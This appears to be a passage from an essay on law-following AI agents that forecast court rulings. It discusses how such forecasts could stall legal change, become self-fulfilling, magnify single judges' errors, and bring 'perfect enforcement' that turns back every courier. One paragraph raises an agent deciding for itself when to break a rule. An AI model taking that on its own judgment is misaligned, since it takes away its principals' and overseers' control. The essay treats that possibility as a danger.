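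Suppose a model predicts a 70 percent chance of a fine for riding a scooter in the park when the true chance is 40 percent, and that 100 riders a year used to end up in court. About 20 cases would be enough to reveal the error, which would take about ten weeks to collect. If 95 of those riders now rely on agents that keep them out of the park, only five cases a year remain, and collecting 20 would take four years.

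Stiglitz sees benefits in better prediction. Parties who agree about who would win tend to settle, which saves them money and leaves courts more time for difficult cases. People, including those who can't afford a lawyer, are more likely to meet their obligations when they know what they are. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., at one point began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case. One of its judges, Harry Edwards, said this might lead some parties to settle to avoid certain panels, and that the court was happy to accommodate them.

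Stiglitz's main worry is that people who rely on predictive models may stop bringing the cases that change the law, because the models learn from past decisions. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Thurgood Marshall, who argued against segregation, had doubted there was a majority to overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast that the plaintiffs would lose. The plaintiffs sued anyway, and he concludes that heavy reliance on prediction would slow legal change but not stop it.

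A law-following agent can help with a lawsuit without adding to this problem, because it is legal to bring a case that will probably lose. The problem is harder to avoid when someone has to break a rule before a court will consider it. The courts protected the Jehovah's Witness children in West Virginia only after the children refused to salute the flag. In the park example, perhaps only a courier contesting a fine can ask the appeal court whether scooters are vehicles.

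A designer could make a narrow exception for minor rules. The agent could send one scooter through if the principal understood the risk, told the warden in advance and agreed to pay any fine, much as a taxpayer can claim a doubtful deduction by disclosing it. This would fit the view of O'Keefe and colleagues that law needs some disobedience to develop. The exception would be dangerous for serious offenses, or for an agent that could decide for itself when to test a rule.

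### Forecasts that come true because agents act on them

Some forecasts could change the law they predict. Under the law of negligence, people must take reasonable precautions. According to Lawfare, research on mock negligence decisions found that jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and that language models do the same. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a court would find a courier company negligent for running scooters without flashing lights. Agents across the country act on the prediction and order the lights, which soon become standard. A few years later, a jury hears that nearly every scooter has them and finds the one company that left them off negligent. The forecast is now correct, although no court or legislature considered whether the lights were worth their cost.

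The influence could also come from a single judge. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a trial judge whose interpretation of a law changed the behavior of every law-following agent at once. Even if all judges acted in good faith, this would magnify the effect of one judge's unusual views or mistakes, and it would give powerful people more reason to pressure judges. After a surprising ruling, some human couriers follow it, some wait for an appeal and some never hear of it, which gives higher courts time to correct a mistake before everyone has acted on it.

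They suggest that panels of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to decide disputes about the law governing such agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. A designer could reduce the danger without new legislation by having agents predict how the highest court with authority over the question would rule, since one trial judge's ruling would be only weak evidence of that.

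Stiglitz points out that courts also control much of the information forecasters need. For example, courts decide when to announce which judges will sit and whether opinions name their authors. Withholding a judge's name until late would push a model toward predicting the court as a whole. It would also make it harder for the public to hold individual judges responsible for what they write.

### Perfect obedience

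Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, questions two hopes for AI in law: that rules could become precise enough to give a single correct answer in every situation, and that nobody would break them. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for "microdirectives", such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one experienced driver on one rainy afternoon.

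Günther writes about rules made and enforced with AI rather than forecasts of courts, but an agent that tells one courier to stay out of one park today gives her something close to a microdirective. He warns that people who receive only personal instructions can't compare their situation with anyone else's, and that solidarity among citizens breaks down. The whole neighborhood can read a posted rule against vehicles and complain about it. He also fears that people who no longer have to interpret rules will lose the ability to judge them, and with it the momentum to change unjust laws.

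Günther himself treats this as a matter of degree, and sees little to object to in a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Another reply is that law-following AI restricts agents and leaves people free to act. A pharmacist who thinks the park rule is foolish can ride the scooter through the gate herself and contest the fine. This reply weakens as agents take over more work, and it would be little help to someone who could no longer travel, pay or publish without one.

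The workshop participants discussed this problem under the name "perfect enforcement". Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automation could bring strict enforcement to rarely enforced rules that legislators never meant to be applied that way. The predicted-ruling rule has this effect because it ignores the chance of being caught. Even if the council expected wardens to overlook a quiet scooter on an empty path, a magistrate might still fine any rider whose case reached court, and in that case the agent would turn back every courier.
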